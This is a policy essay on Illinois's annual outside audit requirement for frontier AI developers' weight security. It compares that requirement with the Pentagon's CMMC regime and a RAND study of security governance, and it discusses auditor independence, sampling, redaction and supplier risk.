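Each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

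The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. Since the Act names no security standard, the auditor has to measure weight security against the developer's own framework. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor can look for copies that only one person approved. If it requires only "access controls appropriate to the risk", the auditor can confirm that access controls exist and perhaps that the developer considered the risk, but would have little basis for objecting that one administrator can copy everything. The Act also refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but those govern how auditors work, not how a company should protect its weights.

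The auditor might not be a security specialist either. The Act requires experience with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". A firm that is excellent at testing whether a model will help build a weapon could fit that description even if it has never inspected a data center.

The state may also learn less than the auditor does. The developer sends the Attorney General a redacted report and may remove details to protect its cybersecurity. A developer could justify removing a finding that one person can copy the weights, so the Attorney General, who is responsible for enforcement, might have to find another way to get it.

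A named standard would make the audit more specific and probably more expensive. If Illinois required SP 800-53's high baseline plus two-person approval for every copy of the weights, the auditor would check each item on that list, and the Attorney General could compare the results across developers. The auditor would need security engineers, and the state would have to decide how thoroughly they should test each control.

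That decision can determine whether an auditor finds violations. Suppose a developer copied its weights 2,000 times in a year and skipped the second approval 20 times. An auditor who checked 60 random copies would have less than an even chance of finding any violation. A program that checked every log entry would find all 20, provided the log was complete. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has complained that CMMC focuses too much on assessments at one point in time. For a rule like two-person approval, a regulator could require developers to run the full check every week and have the auditor confirm that nobody had tampered with the log.

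### What other industries' regimes suggest

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in eight American security regimes (their text counts seven), covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, government cloud services, classified contracts and defense contractors. They concluded that a working regime has four elements, and that weakness in any of them tends to reduce compliance. Defense contracting and the Illinois Act are weak in different elements.

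| Element | Defense contractors, late 2026 | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | The Pentagon, with too few private assessors for its original plan | A state emergency agency and the Attorney General, relying on auditors that developers hire |
| Security requirements | 110 requirements in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
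| Compliance verification | Self-assessment and some government assessments | A yearly outside audit |
| Enforcement mechanisms | Loss of contracts, False Claims Act | State fines |

The Pentagon has put most of its outside checks on hold, although its cybersecurity requirements are detailed. Illinois requires an outside audit every year but does not specify what level of security the auditor should find.

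Compliance checks have failed in other regimes. The number of federal investigators for health records fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, with just 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. In the payment card industry, independent tests found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. When the program that approves cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved ones.

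These examples are useful warnings but weaker evidence about what works, because Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on companies' actual security to say which regimes produce the best results. Their 17 interviews, conducted between January and March 2025, were mostly about which protections AI companies find difficult and how the government could help. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

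The strictest of several AI regimes sketched in the study would have a new body in the Commerce Department inspect developers and try to break into their systems. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. Those ratings are their own judgment, but the break-in tests address a real limit of the defense model, which mostly checks whether a company has the right controls and not whether they would stop a thief.

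### From many small suppliers to a few large developers

The cost complaint that helped stop Phase II is weak when applied to a frontier developer. By the Small Business Administration's estimate, certification would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.12 percent of that revenue. A proper assessment of a training cluster would cost more, but a frontier developer could afford even ten times as much.

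A frontier AI regulator would also face a shortage of assessors, though it would need a few good teams instead of thousands of assessors. Those teams would need skills that an ordinary CMMC assessor probably lacks, and many of the people who understand frontier training systems work for the companies the teams would inspect.

Auditors' independence would be harder to protect than in defense contracting. An assessment firm with hundreds of potential clients can afford to fail one of them, but a firm that audits four frontier developers and does little else would risk a quarter of its income by doing so. The Illinois rule on fees doesn't prevent this, because an unhappy developer can hire someone else the next year. The state could assign the auditors, or at least require a developer to explain publicly why it dropped one.

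AI developers and defense contractors also have different incentives to be honest. A contractor guards the government's data, while a developer guards its own most valuable asset and is unlikely to neglect it as badly as LOGZONE allegedly neglected the Navy's data. The developer may still be tempted to exaggerate its compliance when a control slows down research. That temptation alone seems to justify an outside check, especially since the usual objections about cost are weak here.

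The defense record applies most directly to AI developers' suppliers. The companies that maintain a developer's data centers or run its support systems may be small. The intruders who used Anthropic's Mythos without permission reportedly got in through a vendor. Requiring every supplier to hold a certificate would probably recreate the costs and queues that the Pentagon ran into. A legislature could avoid most of them by limiting the requirement to suppliers whose staff or software can access the model weights.
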